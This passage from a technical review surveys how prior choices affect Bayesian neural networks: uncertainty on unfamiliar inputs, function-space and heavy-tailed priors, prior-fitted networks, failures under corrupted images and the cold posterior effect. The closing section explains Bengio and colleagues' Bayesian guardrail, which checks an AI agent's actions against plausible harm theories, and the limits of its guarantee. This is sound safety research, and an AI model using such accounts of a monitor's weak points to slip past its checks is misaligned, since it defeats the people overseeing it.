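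Wilson expects uncertainty to grow away from the data because more functions fit the observations there. Whether it does depends on which functions the prior includes. If all the functions with substantial posterior probability agree on an unfamiliar input, averaging over them adds no uncertainty, so the uncertainty estimate may not be useful there.

### Why unfamiliar inputs need a suitable function prior

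D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, consider a prior that allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data show which one is right, no epistemic uncertainty is left, even for inputs unlike any seen before. This confidence is justified if the true function is one of the two, but it means the model can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

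For a Gaussian process, the variance of the function at a new input is

prior variance at that input − reduction due to the data

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is a common kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs. With this kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere and training data reduce it substantially only nearby, so high posterior variance indicates an input far from the training data. With the ReLU kernel, the prior variance differs between inputs, and training data can also greatly reduce the variance at distant inputs.

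Suppose someone measures a function at x = −10 and x = 10, with a measurement error of standard deviation 2. The next table gives the standard deviation of the function value for the infinitely wide ReLU network described earlier and for an RBF kernel with prior standard deviation 10 and length scale 1.

| Input | ReLU network | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10, where there is a measurement | 1.96 | 1.96 |
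| 0, in the gap | 0.86 | 10.0 |
| 20, beyond the data | 4.03 | 10.0 |

The ReLU network's predictions are less uncertain in the gap than at the data points, because its prior variance is lowest near zero. An alarm set to go off when the standard deviation exceeds 3 would therefore stay silent in the gap. With a measurement error of 0.5, the network's uncertainty would be lowest at the data points, but its standard deviation in the gap would still be only about 0.85, compared with 10 for the RBF kernel. The measurements do not show which kernel describes the gap correctly.

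D'Angelo and Henning found similar behaviour with exact calculations for infinitely wide networks and with careful sampling for finite ones. In one experiment, they trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of handwritten digits. Its highest uncertainty for a test digit was much higher than its lowest uncertainty for a picture of clothing, although it was not trained on clothing. Comparing these extremes shows that the uncertainties for the two groups overlap, but not by how much. In another experiment, the same network fitted the training data equally well under two different weight priors, but its uncertainty away from those data was very different.

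Networks can be designed to behave more like the RBF kernel, for instance by using cosine activations. D'Angelo and Henning showed this on problems with few inputs, and they warn that the link between uncertainty and the density of the data is likely to weaken badly as the number of inputs grows. Such designs may also be less accurate. On data with a repeating pattern, a kernel with built-in repetition had an average test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, although results varied widely between runs. But the repeating kernel also gave low uncertainty far from the data, which is right only if the pattern continues there.

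The warning signal also depends on separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since a blurred picture of a familiar object should not count as unfamiliar. *JUCAL* (2026) reports that the ratio between the two in Bayesian neural networks is highly sensitive to the prior.

### An early test with unknown classes

Silvestro and Andermann measured the effect of the prior by leaving whole classes out of training. The four datasets were Italian wines, influenza viruses, synthetic data with overlapping classes, and handwritten digits. They trained small networks, with at most 20 units in a hidden layer, on each dataset under four weight priors: uniform between −5 and 5, normal, Laplace (which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal), and Cauchy (heavier tails still, here cut off at ±5). They tested the networks on examples from the missing classes and counted how often a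 network assigned one to a known class with more than 95% probability. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random units and observing how the answer changes.

| Confident errors on unknown classes | Uniform | Normal | Cauchy | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wines | 4.2% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 31% |
| Influenza viruses | 1.4% | 4.0% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 33% |
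| Synthetic data | 23% | 15% | 13% | 15% | 63% |
| Digits | 9.8% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 30% |

The most striking results are for influenza, where accuracy on known virus types was essentially perfect under all four priors, but the normal prior produced at least 40 times as many confident errors on unknown types as the Laplace prior. No prior was best on every dataset. The differences for wines mean little because the missing class had only 48 wines, and each step between values in the table represents one wine.

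Every prior did far better than dropout, which supports Wilson's case for averaging. That advantage may not carry over to larger networks, because D'Angelo and Henning say Bayesian networks often detect unfamiliar inputs only marginally better than models without epistemic uncertainty.

Silvestro and Andermann recommend comparing several priors on validation data. But the priors that did best on known classes were not reliably the best on unknown ones, so the validation data would have to include unknown classes. A developer can simulate these by leaving out some known classes, as in this experiment, but the prior that does best on the left-out classes may not do best on the unknown classes that appear later.

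### Priors set directly on functions

One remedy is to start with a prior that people can understand, usually a Gaussian process whose kernel sets how smooth or periodic the function should be, and make the network follow it. But a network with finitely many weights can produce only a limited family of functions, and the usual Gaussian process gives that family probability zero. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) explains that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's distribution over functions and the Gaussian process is therefore infinite, so it cannot serve as a training target.

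Practical methods avoid this by comparing functions at a finite set of inputs. The version benchmarked in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) adds a training penalty for departing from the function prior at chosen "context points". Other methods adjust the network so that functions drawn from its weight prior resemble the desired ones. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) found that even a network with one wide hidden layer can match a desired function prior if its activations are also adjustable.

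These methods assume that someone knows what the functions should look like and can choose points that cover the inputs the system will receive. According to *laplax* (2025), a software library that offers one such method, its uncertainty estimates are well calibrated when prior knowledge is available, and a periodic function prior improved predictions in a published example. *laplax* recommends the method especially for scientific problems, where researchers often know a lot about the domain. Covering the inputs is harder, since ten values for each of six sensors give a million combinations, and ten for each of 20 sensors give 10²⁰. D'Angelo and Henning compare choosing the points to training on out-of-distribution data, because both require the developer to anticipate unfamiliar inputs.

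Another approach places the prior on the distribution of the data. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) argues that weight priors cannot distinguish regions full of training data from empty ones. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) instead treats the data distribution as unknown and gives it a Dirichlet process prior, centred on a base distribution that the analyst again has to choose. Each posterior draw mixes the real cases, randomly reweighted, with imaginary cases from the base distribution, and training a network on that mixture gives one sample. With 1,000 real cases and a prior strength of 10, the imaginary cases get about 1% of the weight on average. The method is meant to preserve uncertainty where there are no data, but it can do so reliably only where the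 base distribution puts imaginary cases with suitably varied outcomes.

### Structured and heavy-tailed weight priors

Other researchers still place the prior on the weights but replace the identical normal distributions. Heavy-tailed priors pull most weights close to zero while letting a few be large. They suit problems where only some inputs matter.

Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, also make the weights compete. The weight from input k to hidden unit j has the prior

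w_jk ~ Normal(0, τ² × λ_j² × ξ_jk), where the ξ_jk for each unit add up to 1

Here τ sets the overall scale of the layer and λ_j sets the scale of unit j. Together they fix the total variance of the unit's incoming weights, and the shares ξ_jk divide that total among the weights. The shares have a Dirichlet distribution, which can be set so that a few weights get nearly all of the variance.

Arnstad and colleagues tested networks with 16 hidden units on a standard simulated problem where only five of ten inputs matter. With 100 training cases, the typical prediction error was 2.60 under a normal prior, 2.08 under the horseshoe (an established heavy-tailed prior) and 1.89 under the best Dirichlet version. Noise alone would give an error of 1. With 500 cases, the errors were 1.15, 1.11 and 1.11, so the additional data had removed most of the difference between the priors.

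The researchers could delete 80–90% of the weights in the Dirichlet networks trained on abalone shell measurements before accuracy fell, compared with 40–50% for the other two priors. On a breast cancer dataset, small adversarial changes to the input left the predicted class unchanged 76% of the time for one Dirichlet version and 58% for the normal prior. Calibration did not improve. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 3 percentage points under every prior, and the test set of 114 patients was too small to distinguish the priors.

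These priors assume that few inputs matter, and Arnstad and colleagues set the overall scale by guessing that four do. In a simpler linear model, their prior shrank a weak but real effect more than the horseshoe prior did. This could be a problem in safety work, because an input that matters only in rare conditions looks weak in most training data. Apart from the adversarial changes, the test cases resembled the training data, so the experiments show little about unfamiliar inputs.

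### Priors learned from related tasks or simulators

A developer with data from many similar problems can learn a prior from them. The method treats each earlier problem as one draw from an unknown distribution over functions, estimates that distribution and uses it as the prior for the next problem. The method assumes that the new problem comes from the same population as the earlier ones. It also needs many problems, since data from ten factories contain only ten examples of how factories differ, even if each factory supplied a million measurements.

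*Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) draws on simulators instead. For example, running a robot-arm simulator with many plausible values of mass and friction yields a collection of possible functions. While fitting networks to the real data, the method also compares them with these functions at sets of measurement points, which it redraws during training. An expert may find it easier to give a range for friction than for a network weight. But the simulator may omit something that matters, such as a worn joint, and varying its settings will not reveal the omission.

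### Prior-fitted networks

Prior-fitted networks depend on simulation entirely. The developer writes a program that generates artificial datasets, and this program is the prior. *Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors* (2026) describes the training:

1. Generate an artificial dataset and split it into training and test cases.
2. Give the network the training cases with their labels and the test inputs without labels.
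3. Adjust the network's weights to increase the probability that it assigns to the correct test labels.
4. Repeat with new artificial datasets.

In use, the network takes a real dataset and a new input and returns a forecast in one pass, with no further training. The posterior predictive under the simulator's prior is the forecast that does best on average in step 3, so a well-trained network approximates it.

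For the protection system, suppose the simulator draws each artificial system's failure probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and then generates its test record. Among artificial systems with no failures in 1,000 demands, one in 1,002 fails on the next demand, so the network should learn to forecast that probability. If the simulator draws from Beta(1, 9999) instead, the same record should lead to a forecast of one in 11,000.

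TabPFN is the best-known series of such networks, designed for data in tables. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes TabPFN's uncertainty as tightly linked to the designed prior. Later versions of TabPFN add missing values, irrelevant columns and outliers to the artificial data to make it more realistic. The technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists medical research uses, including diagnosing strokes and recommending treatment for breast cancer.

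*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tested TabPFN on numerical summaries of images and other data, and found that it had the best average rank on both measures of calibration, while logistic regression was slightly more accurate. But as *JUCAL* notes, TabPFN outputs only total uncertainty. Its users cannot tell directly whether a 50% forecast reflects a noisy outcome or a lack of relevant data.

A prior-fitted network can also fail to learn the forecasts that its own prior implies. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, compared such networks with a reference calculation and found that they generally came very close. The remaining errors were mostly in situations that are rare under the prior, and some persisted in larger models. In the protection-system example with the uniform prior, only one artificial system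 in 1,001 completes 1,000 demands without failure, so the network would get little training on the record that matters most. In the study, separately trained networks disagreed in rare situations, and averaging their forecasts reduced the errors, although averaging can't correct the prior itself.

Other errors appear when the real data come from a process that the simulator cannot produce. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that the network receives the new inputs as well as the labelled cases, and may use both to infer what kind of dataset it has been given. For such data, this can favour simulated processes that describe the inputs well but predict the labels badly. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) shows that the simulator also carries an implicit prior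 on the effect of a treatment, which can bias estimates of that effect.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, warn that prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) can fail silently when conditions change, and they propose an alarm that needs no labels for the new cases. The method retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original forecasts on a batch of new cases while staying accurate on a set of familiar ones. The network can do both well only if the new cases are very different from the familiar ones, and the alarm goes off when it does. On 14 datasets, the alarm matched or outperformed existing methods at detecting harmful changes and gave markedly fewer false alarms for harmless ones. Its proof covers only sufficiently severe changes, and because the method judges whole batches, it was not built to catch a single dangerous case among ordinary ones.

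## Neural-network priors under shifted inputs and altered posteriors

Developers often choose Bayesian neural networks because they expect the inputs in service to differ from those in training. Most early tests used fast approximations to the posterior, so it was hard to tell whether the results came from the prior or the approximation. In 2021 researchers sampled almost exactly from the posterior of a practical image network. The Bayesian network did better than an ordinarily trained one on familiar images but much worse on some altered ones.

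### Near-exact sampling on corrupted images

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled from neural-network posteriors using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where lower ground has higher posterior density, and records the position at intervals. In the long run, the recorded positions are samples from the exact posterior. The researchers used 512 specialised processors, and sampling for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They could not prove that the sampler had converged, but separate runs gave nearly the same predictions for most test images.

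They then tested the network on copies of the test images corrupted in 16 ways, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. This is covariate shift because the corruptions change the images but not their correct labels. The table compares the average accuracy of several methods that use the same network design.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exact sampling | 89.6% | 70.9% |
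| One network, ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Separate normal distribution for each weight | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Cheaper, less exact sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% |

On corrupted images, near-exact sampling lost its whole advantage over a single network and fell well behind the rougher approximations. For some corruptions, the gap was far larger than average. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report that under the strongest pixelation, which left the images clearly recognisable to people, the Bayesian network classified 44% correctly and the single network (the MAP estimate) 69%. On ordinary images, the Bayesian network was more than five percentage points more accurate.

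They repeated the comparison with smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The baselines were a MAP estimate and an ensemble of ten separately trained MAP estimates. Among convolutional networks tested on digits corrupted by fog or brightening, the Bayesian network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When photographs of house numbers replaced the handwritten digits, the Bayesian networks were nearly 20 points less accurate than the MAP estimate. The Bayesian networks did relatively well when the digits were only shifted, rotated or resized.

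Low accuracy would matter less if the network's confidence were also low. In the earlier sampling study, the network's confidence helped identify images from other datasets. It was lower for a photograph of a house number than for a CIFAR-10 image in 88% of pairs, compared with 85% for the ensemble. A specialised detector reached 99%. On heavily pixelated images, the smaller Bayesian network was worse than the MAP estimate even on measures that reward appropriate uncertainty. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also argue that a good model should not become almost completely uncertain about an image that has changed only slightly.

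### Pixels that were always black

The explanation starts with the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are black in every training image. Let w be the weight that connects one such pixel to a unit in the first hidden layer, and let W′ be all the other weights in the network. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove the following lemma. If an input is zero in every training case, and the prior on w is independent of the prior on W′, then

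p(w, W′ | D) = p(w) × p(W′ | D)

The posterior for w is therefore its prior, for the same reason as with the sensor that always read zero.

The MAP estimate sets w to the peak of its prior, which is zero for a normal prior centred on zero. A Bayesian network instead draws a new value of w for each posterior sample. The value of w doesn't affect the predictions while the pixel stays black.

Suppose now that 100 pixels were black throughout training and a corruption raises each of them to an intensity of 1. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight, every hidden unit receives an extra random input with standard deviation

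0.1 × √100 = 1

Under the MAP estimate, the extra input is zero. In linear regression, random weights of this kind widen the forecast but leave its average unchanged. In a network, the nonlinear activations can also shift the average. For example, if a ReLU unit's other inputs add up to zero, its output is zero under the MAP estimate but averages about 0.40 over the posterior. Later layers then receive signals that were absent in training, and averaging over many samples does not cancel the error.

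The MAP estimate does well here because the corrupted pixels carry no information about the digit. The same behaviour could be dangerous elsewhere. If a control system had a warning light that never came on during training, the light coming on later would not change a MAP estimate's predictions or raise its uncertainty. The Bayesian network would at least produce varied predictions, although their average could be poor.

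Weight decay pulls these weights to zero in ordinary training. Without it, the training loss has no slope with respect to w, so the weight keeps its random starting value. Networks usually start with small weights, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that this made training without weight decay fairly robust. When they started the weights at larger values, accuracy fell on most corruptions.

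### Linear dependencies between inputs

Few datasets have many inputs that never vary, and developers could simply delete them. But the same problem arises whenever the inputs in training satisfy a fixed linear relation. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal intensity. Their combined contribution to a hidden unit is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2

The last term is zero throughout training, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights. With independent normal priors of equal variance, the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior distribution. If noise later makes the two pixels unequal, the network multiplies their difference by a random number. More generally, for each direction in which the training inputs do not vary, one combination of each hidden unit's weights keeps its prior distribution.

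Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this by examining a fully connected network's sampled weights along the directions in which the digit images vary most and least. Along the directions of least variation, the sampled weights had almost exactly their prior distribution, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise to the images along the 50 directions of least variation greatly reduced the Bayesian network's accuracy but hardly affected that of the MAP estimate. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

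In a convolutional network, always-black pixels need not cause trouble, because the same filter weights also process active pixels elsewhere in the image. The network is vulnerable if all the small patches that a filter processes satisfy a linear relation. Noise breaks such relations, but shifting the whole image does not, which agrees with the pattern of failures. The network that scored 44% under pixelation was convolutional, so this version of the argument applies to it. The direct tests of the mechanism used smaller networks, though the larger network had similar weaknesses to noise and blur.

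A small training set can also leave directions without data. With 50 training digits, the MAP estimate classified 66% of test digits correctly and the Bayesian network 53%. With 1,000, both reached 90%.

Approximating the posterior can hide the problem. An ensemble of MAP estimates has the same near-zero weights as its members. Mean-field variational inference fits a separate normal distribution to each weight, so it cannot represent a distribution that is narrow for w₁ + w₂ and wide for w₁ − w₂. Instead, it gives both weights fairly narrow distributions. The table gives accuracies for a fully connected network on MNIST.

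| Digits | MAP estimate | Near-exact sampling | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| With random noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Brightened | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| With a stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| With motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |

The three methods differ by less than a percentage point on ordinary digits, so testing only on those digits would give no reason to expect the 47-point gap that appears when the images are brightened.

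### Priors that use the training inputs

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that keeps the weights small in directions without data. For the first layer of a fully connected network, it is

w ~ Normal(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. If the inputs have variance v in some direction, the prior variance of the weights in that direction is αv + ε. In directions where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is ε. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. For convolutional networks, the researchers calculate Σ from image patches.

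This brought Bayesian networks close to the ensemble for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. However, the Bayesian network still did worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 when the contrast changed. For the convolutional network on MNIST, accuracy on noisy digits rose from 33% to 58%, but fog and brightening remained a problem.

The reason is that these two corruptions raise the average intensity of the image. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. The researchers therefore tried a second prior that favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It greatly improved accuracy under fog and brightening but did not help with random noise. Changing only the family of the prior, to Laplace, Student-t or the other standard priors they tried, was less effective and never removed the weakness to noise,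 fog and brightening.

Like function-space priors, these designs require the developer to anticipate how the inputs will change. The covariance prior assumes that directions with little variation in training will not matter later, which would be wrong for the warning light. It also gives large weights to whatever varied most, even if that variation was an accident of the dataset. In one experiment, ten added pixels revealed the correct class during training but not in testing. A fully connected network classified 87% of test digits correctly with the covariance prior, compared with 91% with the ordinary normal prior.

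### The cold posterior effect

A year before these experiments, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that Bayesian networks predict better when the posterior is made artificially narrow. They replaced it with

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) × p(w)]^(1/T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. Below 1, the posterior is "cold", with more of its probability near the peak, and as T approaches zero it concentrates on the MAP estimate. The cold posterior effect is the finding that some temperature below 1 gives the best predictions on held-out data.

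Cooling has the same effect as copying the dataset 1/T times and narrowing the prior. With a uniform prior and no failures in 1,000 demands, the posterior density for the protection system's failure probability p is proportional to (1 − p)^1000. Cooling it to T = 0.1 gives (1 − p)^10000, as if the engineers had observed 10,000 demands without a failure. The 95% upper bound on p falls from 0.003 to 0.0003.

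Wenzel and colleagues found the effect in an image network on CIFAR-10 and in a text network classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The image network improved markedly once T was below 0.1, and it still performed better at T = 0.0001 than at T = 1. The text network performed best with T between roughly 0.01 and 0.2. They also found cooling in earlier papers on Bayesian deep learning, including two where it had entered the code by accident. One of these two implementations used T = 1/√50,000, which amounts to counting every training case about 224 times.

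The effect is troubling because the ordinary posterior (T = 1) gives the best forecasts on average if the prior and likelihood are right and the calculation is exact. Wenzel and colleagues checked this on artificial data generated from the prior and model, and T = 1 was indeed best. For real data, at least one of these conditions must fail.

### Competing explanations

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. They drew weights for the image network from its standard normal prior and ran the training images through each untrained network. A typical network gave most of its probability to the same few classes whatever the image, but different networks favoured different classes, so the average over networks hid the problem. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect, and the best temperature fell as they made simpler networks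 deeper or wider. With fewer training examples, the text network at T = 1 deteriorated quickly, while the image network held up better than its MAP estimate.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior…*, tested the prior's role directly by varying dataset size. The log posterior contains one likelihood term for each training case but only one prior term, so the prior matters more in a small dataset. If a bad prior causes the cold posterior effect, the effect should become stronger when a network trains on a random subset of the data. They report a strong link between the effect and the prior.

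*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2022), by Vincent Fortuin and others, provides further evidence for this explanation. As Noci and colleagues describe it, heavy-tailed priors improved fully connected networks and weakened the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, heavy tails could remove the effect but improved performance less. Priors with correlated weights improved convolutional networks without weakening the effect, so a prior can improve forecasts even when the cold posterior effect remains.

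Laurence Aitchison proposed that the cold posterior effect arises from how people build datasets. Suppose S people label each image independently and the dataset keeps only images on which they all agree. The probability of S matching labels is the probability of one label raised to the power S. Each image should then count S times in the likelihood, which resembles cooling to a temperature of about 1/S. Noci and colleagues produced the effect by curating artificial data in this way, but did not find it in a real curated dataset.

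Data augmentation is a stronger candidate explanation for the cold-posterior effect on CIFAR-10. Developers often train on flipped and cropped copies of each image, which add information but are not independent cases. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues turned augmentation off in the code of Wenzel and colleagues, the effect disappeared. But the text network had shown the effect without augmentation. With near-exact sampling, the same text network did best at T = 1. The prior variance also changed, from 1 in the first study to about 1/40 in the second, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the sampler.

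Noci and colleagues concluded that curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the cold posterior effect alone, so they did not expect a simple fix. They also cite work by Ben Adlam and others showing that the effect can occur without approximating the posterior. It appeared in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, because the model overestimated the noise in the data.

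Approximate inference alone can also distort uncertainty estimates. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with a correct prior and likelihood, so any error must come from the approximation. The paper proves that, under a normal prior with the same variance for every weight, the average predictive variance from mean-field inference is at least as large as the exact value on inputs distributed like the training data. People usually expect mean-field inference to report too little uncertainty.

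A small calculation shows why. Suppose there are P inputs that always rise and fall together, scaled so that their overall size does not depend on P. Let the prior variance of the forecast be 1 in every direction, and let the data reduce it to 0.01 in the one direction where they vary. Precision, the inverse of variance, is then 100 in that direction and 1 in the others. Mean-field inference gives every weight the average precision:

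(100 + P − 1)/P

The table gives the resulting forecast variances for inputs of the same overall size.

| | Exact | Mean-field, P = 2 | Mean-field, P = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs like those in training | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Inputs in a direction without data | 1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

With two inputs, the approximation is nearly right on familiar cases, but its variance on unfamiliar ones is a fiftieth of the correct value. With 1,024 inputs, it stays close to the prior even on familiar cases.

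In this model, cooling multiplies all mean-field variances by T. For P = 1,024, a temperature of 0.011 restores the correct variance on familiar inputs but reduces the variance in the other directions to 0.01, a hundredth of the exact value. A developer who tuned the temperature on ordinary held-out data would choose this setting and lose the warning that the model should give on unfamiliar inputs.

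Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict in regression with 500 fixed nonlinear features on real datasets. Temperatures below 1 gave the closest match to exact forecasts on inputs from the training distribution, but inputs outside it needed higher temperatures, often above 1. Their evidence for neural networks is preliminary. On a simple wave-shaped function, a mean-field network with 512-unit layers gave much wider intervals around the training data than one with 16-unit layers.

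### Four prior families and seven inference methods

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared the influence of the prior with that of the approximation. They tested normal, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on the weights, using MNIST, a similar set of clothing images and CIFAR-10, without augmentation. They varied the temperature from 1 down to one ten-millionth and trained each combination three times.

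Two of the seven inference methods were mean-field. A third, the linearised Laplace approximation, fits a normal distribution around the MAP estimate. It is unrelated to the Laplace prior and ran only with priors that its software could handle. The other four train a group of networks jointly, adding a term that makes the networks' weights differ in two of the methods and their outputs differ in the other two.

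The choice of prior family made little difference. For a given dataset and method, the accuracy curves for the different priors largely overlapped at every temperature. Calibration and the quality of the probabilities were also generally similar across priors, though they differed somewhat for one of the group methods on the clothing images.

The inference method mattered much more. Both mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect and had the weakest results even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation gave good probabilities on one measure but was poorly calibrated. The group methods often matched or outperformed ordinary training. Temperature had little influence on group methods that separated the networks by weights, and somewhat more on those that separated them by outputs. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method and tuning the temperature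 before spending much effort on simple prior families.

They warn against concluding that priors are unimportant. All four prior families were simple distributions on weights, with fixed settings such as scale. Priors that reflect the network's structure or are set on functions might have larger effects. They also did limited tuning and chose training settings by accuracy on validation images, which could favour accurate classification over good uncertainty estimates.

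The results also come from standard benchmark images, on which different priors can easily look alike. In the influenza experiment by Silvestro and Andermann, priors that were equally accurate on known viruses differed greatly on unknown ones. The comparison by Cheng and colleagues is therefore a good guide to improving benchmark performance with these methods, but weak evidence about safety on unfamiliar inputs.

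Approximate inference may hide the prior's influence. The 2022 work on heavy-tailed priors found clear differences between priors with sampling but, as Cheng and colleagues point out, little sensitivity with mean-field inference. Yet even with near-exact sampling, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues got similar accuracies on film reviews under three prior families (86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%). They attribute the similarity to the network's architecture, which they think shapes the prior over functions more than the distribution of the weights does.

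### The stated prior and the effective prior

A model's stated prior is the one given in its documentation, such as a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 on every weight. Its forecasts may correspond to a different prior, called the effective prior, which would produce the deployed model's posterior if combined with the stated likelihood using Bayes' rule exactly.

For cooling, the effective prior has a formula. The cold posterior can be rewritten as

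p(D | w) × [p(D | w)^(1/T − 1) × p(w)^(1/T)]

The term in square brackets takes the place of the prior. Unless T = 1, it depends on the data, so nobody could have written it down before training. For the protection system at T = 0.1, it is proportional to (1 − p)^9000, or Beta(1, 9001). The engineers state a uniform prior, but they get the same result as an assessor who adds 9,000 imaginary failure-free demands to the data.

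In directions that the data do not constrain, the likelihood is constant, so cooling only narrows the prior. At T = 0.01, a weight with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 has an effective one of 0.01. This is probably why cold posteriors helped Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues on noisy images, where the problem came from weights whose posterior still matched the prior. Cold posteriors did not help with most other corruptions.

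Other approximations also change which assumptions affect the forecast, though they have no such formula. A MAP estimate replaces the spread of a weight the data did not inform with a single value. Without weight decay, that value depends on how the developer initialized the weights.

This weakens a common defence of Bayesian methods, that stating a prior lets others examine the assumptions. The stated prior may have little to do with the forecasts, so an auditor also needs to know the temperature, the inference method and how augmented data were treated. Cooling may appear in the code under another name. In variational methods, for example, developers often multiply the term that ties the weights to the prior by a factor such as 0.1, which cools the likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged.

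Changing the stated prior and retraining can also mislead an auditor. If the forecasts stay the same, the data may have outweighed the prior, or the approximation may have hidden a dependence on the prior that the exact posterior would show. Tests on inputs that resemble the training data cannot reliably distinguish these cases. An auditor therefore has to examine the whole deployed system, including its forecasts when inputs that were constant in training begin to vary.

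## Safety guarantees that assume the prior includes the truth

Some proposed safeguards for AI agents use a Bayesian posterior to limit the risk of harm in untested situations. The theorems behind them cover changing conditions and agents whose own actions affect the data, but this generality usually requires assuming that the prior gives some weight to the true theory of the world. If that weight is too small, a guarantee can become useless.

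### A veto for every plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail, a program that checks each action before an agent takes it. The guardrail uses a posterior over many theories, each of which fully describes how the observations arise and gives the probability that an action will cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the theories is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm could be dangerous if the right theory is in the minority. Relying on the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but that theory may fit the evidence very badly. The guardrail therefore blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts that it would cause too much harm.

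For example, suppose three theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.09 | 2% |
| C | 0.01 | 90% |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is 1.2%. If the limit is 5%, a guardrail that uses this average allows the action, while one that can reject an action based on theory C alone blocks it.

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. Posterior consistency then implies that, after enough observations, that theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true probability. But this result doesn't establish how many observations are enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent because they depend on its earlier actions.

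For data that are not independent, the guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays on the list of plausible theories if

its posterior ≥ α × (total posterior of this theory and all those ranked above it)

With α = 0.05, theory C drops off the list. With α = 0.005, it stays. Now let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

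then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory on the list

The proof assumes that the data come from the true theory. The reciprocal of that theory's posterior probability then cannot rise on average as data arrive. By a standard inequality, the chance that the reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability. This bound is greater than α, so the true theory stays on the list, and the highest harm estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

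If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million and δ is 0.05, α must be below one in 20 million. A theory with a posterior probability of one in ten million would then be on the list. It could add at most one in ten million to the average forecast of harm, but it could block any action by itself. In the extreme case, the list would contain 20 million equally probable theories, each of which could block an action.

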